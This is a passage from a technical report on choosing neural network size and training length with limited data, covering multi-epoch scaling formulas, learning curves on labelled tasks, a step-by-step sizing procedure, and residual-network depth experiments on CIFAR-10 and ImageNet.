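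| 500M | 3×10^19 | 5B, 2 epochs | 18.16 | 2.5B, 4 epochs | 16.63 |

With a weight decay of 0.1, doubling compute from 5×10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs on 250 million tokens did not lower perplexity, even though the researchers followed their own advice and trained a much larger network for fewer epochs. Training for fewer epochs limits the damage but doesn't make the extra compute useful. With a weight decay of 1.0, the same doubling lowered perplexity by 1.3, and the best number of epochs stayed at 6. At 5×10^18 FLOPs, changing the weight decay improved perplexity more than switching from the effective-data split to the penalty split did.

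This fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that large networks need far more weight decay than usual on a small dataset. It also reduces the disagreement between the formulas. The effective-data formula explains 95% of the variation among multi-epoch runs at a weight decay of 1.0, and 58% at 0.1. Most of its error comes from overfitting that stronger regularization removes.

The best weight decay also depends on the amount of text. Of the four values tested, 3.0 is best above about 3×10^18 FLOPs with 100 million tokens, and above 1.6×10^19 FLOPs with 200 million. With 400 million tokens, 3.0 is never the best within the range the researchers considered.

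### Tests by other groups since May 2026

The closest independent test supports the penalty but gives more moderate advice. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained networks of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, without weight decay or dropout, and compared each run with the same network trained on an equal number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition scaled as (R·N/U)^1.07, almost exactly the one-constant penalty. Of the 80 repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than after that epoch, a result that no effective-data formula can produce. Their additive formula fitted all 175 runs with an error of about 3%, against 13% for the effective-data form.

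Lovelace and colleagues found that model size and epochs should grow together, each roughly as the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving. This happens at about 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for a dataset of 500 million tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion tokens. Beyond that point, their best split reverses direction, and more compute raised the predicted loss however they split it within the range of sizes they tested. Chai and Xiong's main experiment did not cover this region. The two studies therefore roughly agree up to the minimum loss, and past it the evidence comes from the few larger networks that Lovelace and colleagues trained.

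Chai and Xiong also explain why studies disagree about whether larger networks tolerate fewer epochs. When the dataset was fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter network to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When unique text grew in proportion to network size, the best number on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4, because R·N/U in the penalty grows with N only if U stays the same. This is also consistent with the finding that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, four epochs means five unique tokens per parameter, so R·N/U is only 0.6 and the extra loss is tiny.

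Training on each block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. For comparison, the study's 59-million-parameter networks usually had a loss a little above 1 bit per byte. Reshuffling the blocks in every epoch made almost no difference. Computer code, which is more predictable than prose, could be repeated for fewer epochs.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective data but let R* depend on the network and the text:

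R* = K·(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41)

The researchers fitted the formula to networks of 14 million to 600 million parameters, which gave K a value of about 56,000. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, a 14-million-parameter network can get the equivalent of at most about 20 epochs of fresh text from its data, and a 600-million-parameter network about 5 (author's calculation). Extrapolating, the researchers conclude that four epochs is the right number only for networks of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger networks and larger datasets need fewer.

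That last point contradicts Chai and Xiong, who found that repeats keep more of their value when there is more text per parameter. The methods differ in two ways that could matter. Qin and colleagues calculated the value of repeated tokens from a fitted formula, and Chai and Xiong showed that tiny errors in such a formula can change the answer greatly. Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay, up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. When Chai and Xiong used a fitted formula on their own networks, the value of repeats no longer rose with text per parameter, but it didn't consistently fall either. The fitted formula therefore seems to explain only part of the disagreement, and the difference in weight decay may explain the rest.

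If compute is unlimited and every network gets its own best settings, the number of epochs drops out of the problem. Xu and colleagues tuned epochs, weight decay and learning rate for each of 20 combinations of size and text and proposed a formula without epochs:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Because of the single outer power, extra text helps a large network more than a small one. When the researchers fitted the formulas to datasets of up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million, their formula had a typical error of 0.006, against 0.031 for Chinchilla's and 0.033 for Muennighoff and colleagues'. Under this formula, larger networks always help, though by less and less. It does not show how to divide a limited compute budget.

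### Using these formulas below 50 million tokens

Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs of up to 16 epochs on at least 50 million unique tokens. Its penalty always grows with more epochs, so it can't describe double descent. Muennighoff and colleagues saw double descent in networks of 14 million to 83 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, where the loss rose at about 200 epochs and later fell again. Lovelace and colleagues also used the same learning rate and batch size for every network and measured loss on only 1,000 documents.

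Extending the formula to 10 million tokens gives plausible results at first. With unlimited compute and a weight decay of 0.1, the one-constant version has its lowest loss at about 10 million parameters and 25 epochs, and the four-constant version at about 18 million parameters and 23 epochs (calculated for this report). Both sizes are well above the 0.5 million parameters given by the Chinchilla rule and somewhat below the 28.7 million that did best in the BabyLM sweep on 13 million tokens.

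Extending the fits below the measured range also fails for weight decay. Within that range, strong weight decay starts to help sooner when there is less text. But at 10 million tokens, the lowest loss predicted for a weight decay of 1.0 is about 0.2 higher than for 0.1, which would mean strong weight decay never helps. This is probably because the data term grows much faster for the stronger setting as text shrinks (its β is 0.53, against 0.43). For a dataset this small, the formula can help in choosing a range of sizes and epochs to try, but it shouldn't be used to choose the weight decay.

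## What changes with tens of thousands of labelled examples

The formulas so far describe networks that predict the next token of a text. Many people with small datasets instead want a classifier that sorts support tickets into ten categories, a translator for one pair of languages, or something similar. They count their data in labelled examples, often 10,000 to 100,000. They can't use a rule of 20 tokens per parameter to choose a model size until they decide how many tokens each example counts as.

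### Why an example is not a token

A language model predicts every token, so a 200-token text provides about 200 errors to learn from. If that text is a support ticket labelled with a category, a classifier processes all 200 tokens but gets only one error. A longer ticket therefore takes more compute but still has only one label from which the network can learn the task.

For images, the number of tokens depends on how the model divides each image. A transformer that cuts a 32-by-32-pixel photograph into 4-by-4-pixel patches reads 64 tokens, while one that reads every pixel separately reads 1,024. The same 50,000 photographs therefore make 3.2 million or 51 million tokens, and the Chinchilla rule gives 160,000 parameters in the first case and 2.6 million in the second.

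The exponents can shift too. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025) trained networks to predict the next pixel and ran IsoFLOP sweeps scored by how well the networks classified images. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.46 for 16-by-16 images, 0.53 for 32-by-32 images and 0.66 at a higher resolution.

### How much information the labels carry

CIFAR-10, a standard test for image networks, has 50,000 training photographs in ten equally common classes. Each label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so all the labels together carry at most about 166,000 bits. Labels carry less information when the classes are unequal. If 10% of 50,000 emails are spam, each label carries 0.47 bits on average, and the whole set carries about 23,000.

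At 32 bits per parameter, 166,000 bits would fit in about 5,200 parameters. The smallest network trained in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2020) has 27,000 parameters, about five times as many. ResNet-20, a small image network, has 273,000, over 50 times as many. By comparison, 50,000 texts of 200 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, could carry up to 150 million bits.

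A classifier need not be limited to a few thousand parameters, even though almost any network has room to memorize the labels. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) shows why, using a way of measuring information. Suppose a sender has images and their labels, and a receiver has only the images. The sender transmits the labels a few at a time. After each batch, both sides train the same network, from the same random start, on the labels sent so far. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next labels in fewer bits, so a label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

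The sender doesn't transmit the parameters because the receiver can compute them too. A larger network therefore doesn't lengthen the message by itself, and it shortens the message if it predicts better. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 152-layer network gave a message about 180,000 bits shorter than a 50-layer network did. The number of bits in the labels limits how much a network can learn from them, but it doesn't determine how many parameters the network should have.

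### The three regions of a learning curve

A learning curve plots error on unseen data against the number of training examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard description of its shape, based on about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The study predates the work of Kaplan and of Hoffmann, and most of its networks were recurrent, a type that transformers have since replaced. The researchers took subsets of doubling size from each dataset, searched for the best network size on each subset, and scored every network on the same held-out data.

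In the first region, the network has so little data that it does about as well as guessing. On ImageNet, this lasted until roughly 25 images per class.

In the second region, error falls as a power of the number of examples, so each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error. On ImageNet the exponent was −0.309, so a doubling removes about 19% of the errors. In translation it was −0.128, so a doubling removes about 8.5%.

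In the third region, the remaining error comes from wrong labels and ambiguous examples, so more data does not reduce it. Hestness and colleagues did not reach this region on any real task.

You can find out which region a dataset is in by training on subsets of doubling size and comparing each error with the one before. Brigato and Iocchi trained ResNet-20 on parts of CIFAR-10, using randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images. Its error was 53.1% on 800 images, 39.7% on 1,600, 29.0% on 3,200, 20.6% on 6,400 and 15.2% on 12,800. Each doubling removed between 25% and 29% of the errors, so the dataset is in the power-law region and more labels would help. Between 100 and 400 images, a doubling removed only 7% to 10%, because the network was still leaving the first region.

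A learning curve may flatten because it has reached the floor or because the network is too small. In the speech experiments, a network of 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio and one of 6 million at about 860 hours, while one of 87 million kept following the power law to larger amounts of data. If a larger network lowers the flat part of the curve, that part wasn't the floor. Poor settings can also make a curve look as if it is still in the first region. Hestness and colleagues saw badly tuned networks do no better than guessing on datasets that were large enough for the power law.

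It is also hard to tell from the curve where the floor is. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, includes an artificial problem with a known floor, where the loss followed a power law with no visible bend until it was very close to the floor. It is fairly safe to project the loss one doubling ahead, but not ten.

### Small image datasets

Brigato and Iocchi compared three plain convolutional networks with ResNet-20 on subsets of three image datasets, with 10 to 1,280 images per class. The table shows their percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The plain networks used 70% dropout in the last layer, and "augmented" means the researchers randomly shifted and flipped the images in every epoch.

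| Network | Parameters | 100 images | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, small | 27,000 | 29.7 | 40.0 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Plain, medium | 102,000 | 31.5 | 41.3 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 67.6 |
| Plain, large | 398,000 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 273,000 | 23.3 | 31.9 | 44.7 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Plain, large, augmented | 398,000 | 32.5 | 45.5 | 60.3 | 73.0 | 77.2 |
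| ResNet-20, augmented | 273,000 | 26.6 | 38.5 | 60.3 | 79.4 | 84.8 |

The researchers concluded that simple networks can match or beat complex ones when data is scarce. They measured complexity by operations per image, which is highest for ResNet-20 even though it has fewer parameters than the large plain network. Among the plain networks, the largest did best on every subset. The results are therefore evidence about which type of network suits small datasets, but they give no reason to cut the parameter count.

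ResNet-20 overtook the plain network only at 12,800 images without augmentation, but drew level with it at 1,600 when augmentation was used. The settings also differed between the two types of network. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the highest test accuracy reached during each run.

Tuning mattered more in a later benchmark. In *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022) compared an ordinary classifier with ten methods designed for small data. They used five datasets of 500 to 5,994 training images, including skin lesions, satellite pictures and medieval manuscripts, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and batch size of each method with 100 to 250 trials per search. Tuning raised the ordinary classifier's score by about 13 percentage points, after which only one of the ten methods beat it. The best weight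 decay was as high as 0.01, a hundred times the usual value.

Brigato and Iocchi tried three dropout rates on each plain network, but neither study retuned weight decay for each network size. Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023) retuned it for each size in *No Data Augmentation?*, using 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, whose labels carry about 1,700 bits. They kept the network at 16 layers and increased its width. They tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for most widths, and part of that grid for the largest.

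| Change, added to those above | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Narrowest network, tuned on a small validation set | 53.3% |
| Better method of choosing settings | 56.9% |
| No momentum (a running average of past updates) | 58.1% |
| 3 times the width | 62.8% |
| 10 times the width | 65.2% |
| 3 times as many training steps | 65.9% |
| 22 times the width | 66.5% |

Parameters grow with the square of width, so the last network has more than 400 times as many as the first, and it was still slightly better. This agrees with the third view, that larger networks keep helping if each is properly regularized, though the evidence comes from one dataset and the final gain is small.

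The first step in the table came from changing how settings were selected. With 200 validation images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The settings that scored best on validation, at 52.5%, reached 53.3% on the test set, while another combination scored 45.0% on validation and 59.8% on the test set. Brigato and Mougiakakou therefore stopped using validation data. They kept the networks that fitted every training image and chose the one whose parameters had the smallest total magnitude after the first epoch.

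Bornschein and colleagues varied the size of the network and the number of examples, up to the full 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 1.28 million of ImageNet. Even with about 2.3 ImageNet images per class, a network with 16 times as many parameters as the standard one did no worse. On CIFAR-10, a simple network with three hidden layers came close to its best result with 1,024 to 2,048 units per layer, whatever the number of images. A network of that size has 5 million to 15 million parameters, or 100 to 300 for each of the 50,000 images.

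These results disagree with those of Hestness and colleagues, who found that the parameter count of the best image network grew with the number of images to the power 0.573, or about 3.7 times the parameters for ten times the images. Part of the reason may be that the two teams handled overconfidence differently. A large network trained on few examples becomes overconfident, which raises its loss even when its accuracy holds steady. Bornschein and colleagues corrected this by calibrating the network, which meant dividing its scores by a single number tuned on 10% of the data. Hestness and colleagues didn't calibrate, and they deliberately removed weight decay, so large networks were at a disadvantage on their small subsets.

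### Translation from 5,000 sentence pairs

A translation model gets more from each example than a classifier does, because it predicts every token of the translated sentence. Araabi and Monz (2020), in *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English transformers on 5,000 to 165,000 sentence pairs and tuned 15 settings. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The parameter counts below are calculated from the listed dimensions and exclude the embedding tables. The default network has about 44 million parameters.

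| Sentence pairs | English words | Parameters after tuning | BLEU, default | BLEU, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 21M | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 26M | 11.9 | 18.7 |
| 20,000 | 410,000 | 26M | 16.8 | 24.1 |
| 40,000 | 830,000 | 37M | 23.2 | 28.6 |
| 80,000 | 1.6M | 37M | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| 165,000 | 3.4M | 37M | 32.1 | 35.2 |

With the least data, the best network shrank by only about half, and it still had over 200 parameters per English word. Most of the gain came from regularization. With 10,000 pairs, raising dropout from 10% to 30% added 4.3 points, while cutting the feed-forward part of each layer to a quarter of its width added 0.1. With 40,000 pairs, the same cut lowered the score by 0.9 points.

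The study may even understate the best size. Araabi and Monz tuned one setting at a time without revisiting earlier choices, and they chose the widths first, when dropout was still 10%. A wider network might have scored higher with the stronger regularization they settled on later. However, their much larger "big" transformer, which they didn't tune, never scored above 5.5. An older recurrent network, once tuned, also beat the tuned transformer on the smallest sets, up to about 20,000 pairs.

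### Sweeps on other labelled data since 2025

Recent studies find similar results for numbers, tables and physical measurements. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) trained three types of network on between 224 and 114,688 examples to predict numerical quantities. Loss fell as a power of the number of examples for all three. It also generally fell as model size increased, but for one of the quantities it varied irregularly.

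Networks that reproduce the spectra of stars gained far more from extra data and extra parameters. According to *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025), ten times as many spectra cut the squared error 22-fold, and ten times as many parameters cut it 16-fold. The gain from size slowed above about 10 million parameters, or 100 for each of the 100,000 spectra, and the largest networks overfitted the smaller training sets. Each example is a whole spectrum to predict, so 100,000 of them contain far more information than 100,000 class labels.

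*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) reports that larger networks could do better on insurance data, even when trained on small fractions of it, if their architecture suited tables. The best network size for a given amount of compute increased as the data grew from about 100,000 rows to several million.

The most complete IsoFLOP sweep on labelled data is in the particle-physics guide. Its networks classify jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by the kind of particle that produced them. A jet contains about 42.6 particles on average and the network reads each as a token, so training N parameters on D jets takes about 6 × 42.6 × N × D, or 256ND, operations. The three methods used by Hoffmann and colleagues showed the best model size growing with compute to the power 0.52, 0.55 and 0.49. Model and data should therefore grow roughly equally for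 at least one labelled task. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) also reports nearly equal growth for networks that model the forces between atoms.

But the physicists had about 11 billion simulated jets, and equal growth appeared only when there was plenty of data. Even a network of about 10,000 parameters kept improving steeply until it had seen a few hundred million jets, when its size began to limit it. In a simplified version of the task, with each jet compressed to 128 numbers, the threshold was about 100,000 jets. Below it, one tiny network gave the lowest loss at every compute budget. Someone with 50,000 examples may well be below the threshold for their own task, where the Chinchilla rule doesn't help with choosing a model size.

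When the physicists reused a fixed set of jets and stopped each run early, the loss on the smaller sets fell, rose and fell again as networks grew. This is double descent, and keeping weight decay fixed may have contributed to it. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) describes a simpler pattern for a related task. The size of the smallest network able to overfit grew as the number of jets to the power 0.47, and beyond that size the early-stopped loss didn't depend on network size.

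### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Everything above concerns networks trained from random starting values. Many people with 50,000 labelled examples instead fine-tune a network, which means they continue training one that has already been trained on a large dataset. Suppose a language model has a billion parameters and was pretrained at the Chinchilla ratio, on 20 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it for one pass over 50,000 texts of 200 tokens adds 10 million tokens, or 0.05% of what it has already processed. The model would be far too large for the new examples alone, but it learned nearly everything from the earlier text.

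The choice is then between existing networks of different sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that a larger pretrained model improves fine-tuning results more than extra fine-tuning data does. It adds that training more parameters helps little in methods that freeze the original network and train only a small add-on. There can be few sizes to choose from. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), researchers started from two existing medical-image networks and studied only the effect of more data, partly because they couldn't vary the network size.

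Pretraining also needs source data that resembles the task. Most pretrained image networks expect three colour channels, while the satellite pictures in the 2022 benchmark have 13. Brigato and colleagues got 9.5% higher accuracy by training from scratch on all 13 channels than on only the three visible ones. For such data, the model size has to be chosen by experiment.

### A procedure for choosing a size

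The steps below use 50,000 labelled images as the example.

1. **Hold out data.** Set aside 5,000 images for choosing between networks and another 5,000 for a final test, which leaves 40,000 for training. At 90% accuracy, 5,000 images give a standard error of about 0.4 points. Remove duplicates first, since about 3.3% of CIFAR-10's original test images also appear in its training set.

2. **Train on growing subsets.** Use 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 images, each subset containing the one before, and score every network on the same held-out images. Begin with one medium-sized network. If it does no better than guessing, check its settings before concluding that there is too little data.

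3. **Sweep size, and retune each time.** Train at least four widths, each double the last, so that the largest network has about 64 times the parameters of the smallest. For each one, search again over learning rate, weight decay and training length, and include weight decays up to 100 times the default. If the best value is the highest or lowest tried, extend the range. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) warns that small networks are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones.

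4. **Save compute with the smaller subsets, but check the result.** Bornschein and colleagues found that sufficiently large, well-tuned networks keep the same ranking on subsets of any size, and offer this as a hypothesis. The ranking in Brigato and Iocchi's table did change with more data, though those networks were small and only lightly tuned. It's safer to discard the clearly worse networks on 10,000 images, then retune the best two or three on all 40,000 and repeat each with several random seeds.

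5. **Read the curves.** Plot error against size for the full training set. If error is still falling at the largest network, train a larger one, unless it would be too slow to use. If the curve has levelled off, take the smallest network on the flat part. If error rises even after retuning, take the size at the lowest point. If accuracy and loss disagree, calibrate the networks and compare the losses again.

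6. **Compare the value of more labels.** Plot the best error on each subset against the number of images. Suppose it is 10% at 40,000 images and the last few doublings each removed a fifth of the errors. Another 40,000 labels should then bring it to about 8%. If doubling the parameters gains only a few tenths of a point, the labels are the better investment.

The 5,000 test images are for scoring the network once, after it has been chosen, because choosing between networks by their test scores would make the result look better than it is.

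## Why a deeper network can do worse

Most of the small-data sweeps described so far made networks larger by widening them. Adding layers instead often makes results worse past some depth, and researchers disagree about why. The deeper network may train poorly and fail to fit even its training examples, or it may overfit. The remedies conflict, because stronger regularization can fix overfitting but makes underfitting worse.

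### Telling failed training from overfitting

Comparing the networks on both training and unseen examples separates the two explanations. If the deeper network makes more errors on the training examples, training has failed, which researchers call degradation. If it does at least as well on the training examples but worse on unseen ones, it has overfitted.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) argues that a deeper network should be able to match a shallower one's training error. Adding 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged to a trained 20-layer network gives a 56-layer network with exactly the same outputs. At least one setting of the larger network's parameters therefore has a training error as low as the smaller network's. If training ends with a higher error, the training procedure failed to find that setting.

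Dropout and image augmentation make the training examples harder, so training error should be measured with both turned off when comparing a deeper network with a shallower one. If training error reaches zero in both networks, their training loss may still differ. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) recommends looking at training loss when a deeper network does worse, because overfitting can also affect validation results.

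| Deeper network on training data | On unseen data | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Failed training | Residual connections, smaller starting weights, a lower learning rate at the start |
| Same or better | Worse | Overfitting | More weight decay, dropping layers at random, more data, fewer layers |
| Slightly worse | Better | Regularization is helping | Keep the change |

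### Plain networks on CIFAR-10

Kaiming He and colleagues ran the test on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Their "plain" networks were stacks of convolutional layers, which compute each output from a small patch of the layer below. The networks had 20, 32, 44 or 56 layers, and both training and test error rose with depth. A plain network of 110 layers had an error above 60%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

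The same thing happened on ImageNet. A plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one, and its training error was higher throughout training. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem.

The usual suspected cause was the vanishing gradient. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by each layer's weights in turn, so the signal can shrink to almost nothing before it reaches the early layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this unlikely in their networks because they used batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread, and the gradients they measured had not vanished. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but did not explain why.

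Later work on plain networks also points to training as the cause. *All You Need is Beyond a Good Init* (2017) used almost the same CIFAR-10 architectures but changed how the weights were initialized and trained, which partly solved the degradation problem without residual connections.

### Residual connections

He and colleagues' own solution was to add each block's input to its output. If x is the input to a block of two or three layers and F(x) is what those layers compute, the block passes on

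y = F(x) + x

With a residual connection, the layers only have to learn the difference between their input and the output the network needs. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push the block's weights toward zero, which is easier than teaching several nonlinear layers to copy their input. The connection adds no parameters and almost no computation.

On ImageNet, adding residual connections made the 34-layer network more accurate than the 18-layer one, reversing the ranking of the plain networks. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer residual network, and its training error was also considerably lower. At 18 layers, the plain and residual networks were about equally accurate, but the residual one learned faster. On CIFAR-10, the residual networks' error fell with every increase in depth up to 110 layers.

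| Layers | Parameters | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27M | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46M | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66M | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85M | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7M | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4M | 7.93% |

Residual connections may reduce degradation without always removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks after a fixed number of epochs. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones.

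### The network with 1,202 layers

The 1,202-layer network in the last row of the table has a different problem. It fitted its training data about as well as the 110-layer network, with a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 1.5 percentage points higher. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 110-layer network's test error averaged 6.61% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points.

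He and colleagues blamed overfitting. They thought the network, with 19.4 million parameters, or 388 per image, might be unnecessarily large for such a small dataset. They had used a weight decay of 0.0001 and simple augmentation but no dropout, and suggested that stronger regularization might improve the result.

Part of the gap came from the training recipe. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) retrained the 1,202-layer network for 300 epochs instead of about 164, and used the error on 5,000 validation images to choose which epoch to report. Its test error was then 6.67%, against 6.41% for their 110-layer network. The gap shrank from 150 test images to 26.

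### Clearing the path between layers

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, looked for the trouble in the residual block itself. The original block applied a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, after adding x to F(x). Every block could therefore alter the signal that the shortcut was supposed to carry unchanged. They moved the ReLU and the batch normalization to the start of F, which left nothing on the shortcut except addition. The output of any later block L is then the output of any earlier block l plus a sum:

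x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

For the backward pass, this gives

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂/∂x_l of the sum of the F terms)

where E is the loss. The 1 means that part of the error signal reaches every block directly, however many layers lie between. If each shortcut instead multiplied its input by 0.5, the 1 would become 0.5 to the power of the number of blocks. A 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and 0.5^54 is about 6×10^(−17).

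Experiments supported this. Halving both the shortcut and F in a 110-layer network raised its test error from 6.61% to 12.35%, and its training error rose too. Replacing each shortcut with a small convolutional layer raised test error to 12.22%, again with a higher training error. That layer could have learned to copy its input, so the modified network could represent everything the original could, and the higher error must have come from training.

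| Dataset and depth | Error, original block | Error, clear shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 164 layers | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,001 layers | 7.61% | 4.92% |
| CIFAR-100, 164 layers | 25.16% | 24.33% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,001 layers | 27.82% | 22.71% |

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, but they are sorted into 100 classes. On both datasets, going from 164 to 1,001 layers raised the error with the original block but lowered it with the clear shortcut.

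The 1,001-layer network's training error fell very slowly at first with the original block, but with the clear shortcut the network reached the lowest training loss of any in the study. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* also found that the original design had a higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164, and that it did not start to converge at 2,000. The training loss of the paper's modified design kept improving as depth increased to 3,002 layers.

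So failed training explains at least part of the poor results at around 1,000 layers. This doesn't prove He and colleagues wrong about the 1,202-layer network, which used blocks of two layers, while the 1,001-layer network used blocks of three. But the 1,202-layer network's training error of below 0.1% shows only that it eventually fitted its training images, and a slow start could still have led it to a worse solution.

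The new block, with its clear shortcut, also reduced overfitting. At 110 and 164 layers, it ended training with a slightly higher training loss than the original block but a lower test error. He and colleagues credited batch normalization, which rescales the input to every layer with weights in the new block. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network with the original block also overfit. It had a lower training error than a 152-layer one but a higher validation error, 21.8% against 21.3%. With the new block, the 200-layer network's validation error was 20.7%.

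### Dropping layers at random

Huang and colleagues kept the original block and changed the training. In their method, called stochastic depth, each training step skips a random set of blocks, so that only the shortcut remains in their place. Block number ℓ out of L stays in with probability

p_ℓ = 1 − 0.5 × ℓ/L

During training, the first blocks are almost always present and the last is present half the time, so a 54-block network trains with about 40 blocks on average. At test time all the blocks are active, and each block's output is multiplied by p_ℓ, the probability that it was present during training.

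| Layers | Test error, all blocks always active | Test error, stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| 1,202 | 6.67% | 4.91% |

The 1,202-layer network went from slightly worse than the 110-layer one to slightly better, though its training images and its parameter count of 19.4 million stayed the same. So 50,000 images can be enough to train a network that deep with the right method.

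It is less clear why stochastic depth works. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Skipping blocks resembles training many networks of different depths and averaging them, which regularizes the network. It also shortens the path that the error signal travels, and they measured larger gradients in the first block throughout training. The ImageNet result favours regularization, since a method that mainly prevents overfitting should help less with more data. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and a 152-layer network trained on it had no lower error with stochastic depth (21.98%) than without (21.78%). Huang and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to benefit on ImageNet. Ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement on their 110-layer CIFAR-10 network.

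### Wider networks with fewer layers

Parameter count alone does not explain why the 1,202-layer network did badly, because wider, shallower networks with as many parameters did better. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) reports this result for networks made by multiplying the width of the thin CIFAR-10 networks by up to 12 and cutting the depth to between 16 and 40 layers.

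| Layers | Width multiplier | Parameters | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 11.0M | 4.81% |
| 22 | 8 | 17.2M | 4.38% |
| 40 | 8 | 35.7M | 4.66% |
| 16 | 10 | 17.1M | 4.56% |
| 22 | 10 | 26.8M | 4.44% |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5M | 4.17% |

The 28-layer network has 730 parameters per image, nearly twice as many as the 1,202-layer network, and roughly half its error. (Zagoruyko and Komodakis list the 1,202-layer network at 10.2 million parameters, but its dimensions give the 19.4 million that He and colleagues report.) Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained their networks with five times the weight decay He and colleagues used, so the two networks differ in more than shape.

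At a width multiplier of 8, going from 22 to 40 layers raised the error by 0.28 points. The number of parameters can't be the whole reason, because a wider 28-layer network had slightly more parameters than the 40-layer one and a lower error than either. Zagoruyko and Komodakis concluded that extra depth and width both help until the network needs stronger regularization. With dropout, a network with 40 layers and a multiplier of 10 reached 3.8% error, their best CIFAR-10 result, and the 28-layer network reached 3.89%. The 3.8% comes from a single run, so it shows only that the deeper network was no longer clearly worse.

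They also offer a reason why very thin, deep networks gain so little from each layer. A shortcut lets the signal bypass a block, and nothing in training forces the block to learn anything useful, so many blocks may contribute almost nothing. He and colleagues had seen something similar in 2015, when they measured layer outputs and found that each layer changed the signal less in deeper networks.

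### A best depth in networks that fit their data

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, make the strongest case that adding layers can hurt test performance even when training succeeds. They trained residual networks of 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 500 epochs. At three widths, test loss fell and then rose as depth increased, although the networks fitted essentially all their training images. Widening such networks at a fixed depth lowered test error.

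The same pattern appeared with only 5,000 images and in plain convolutional networks. It didn't appear in the narrowest residual networks, whose test loss levelled off instead of rising. Those networks had not fitted their training data even at large depths, which suggests that test loss starts to rise only after a network can fit all its training data.

The residual networks have four stages, and beyond 30 layers every added block went into the third, so the results are weaker evidence about depth in general. In a separate comparison, Nichani and colleagues found that adding blocks to the third stage did more harm than adding them to the first, so the effect depends on where the layers go as well as how many there are.

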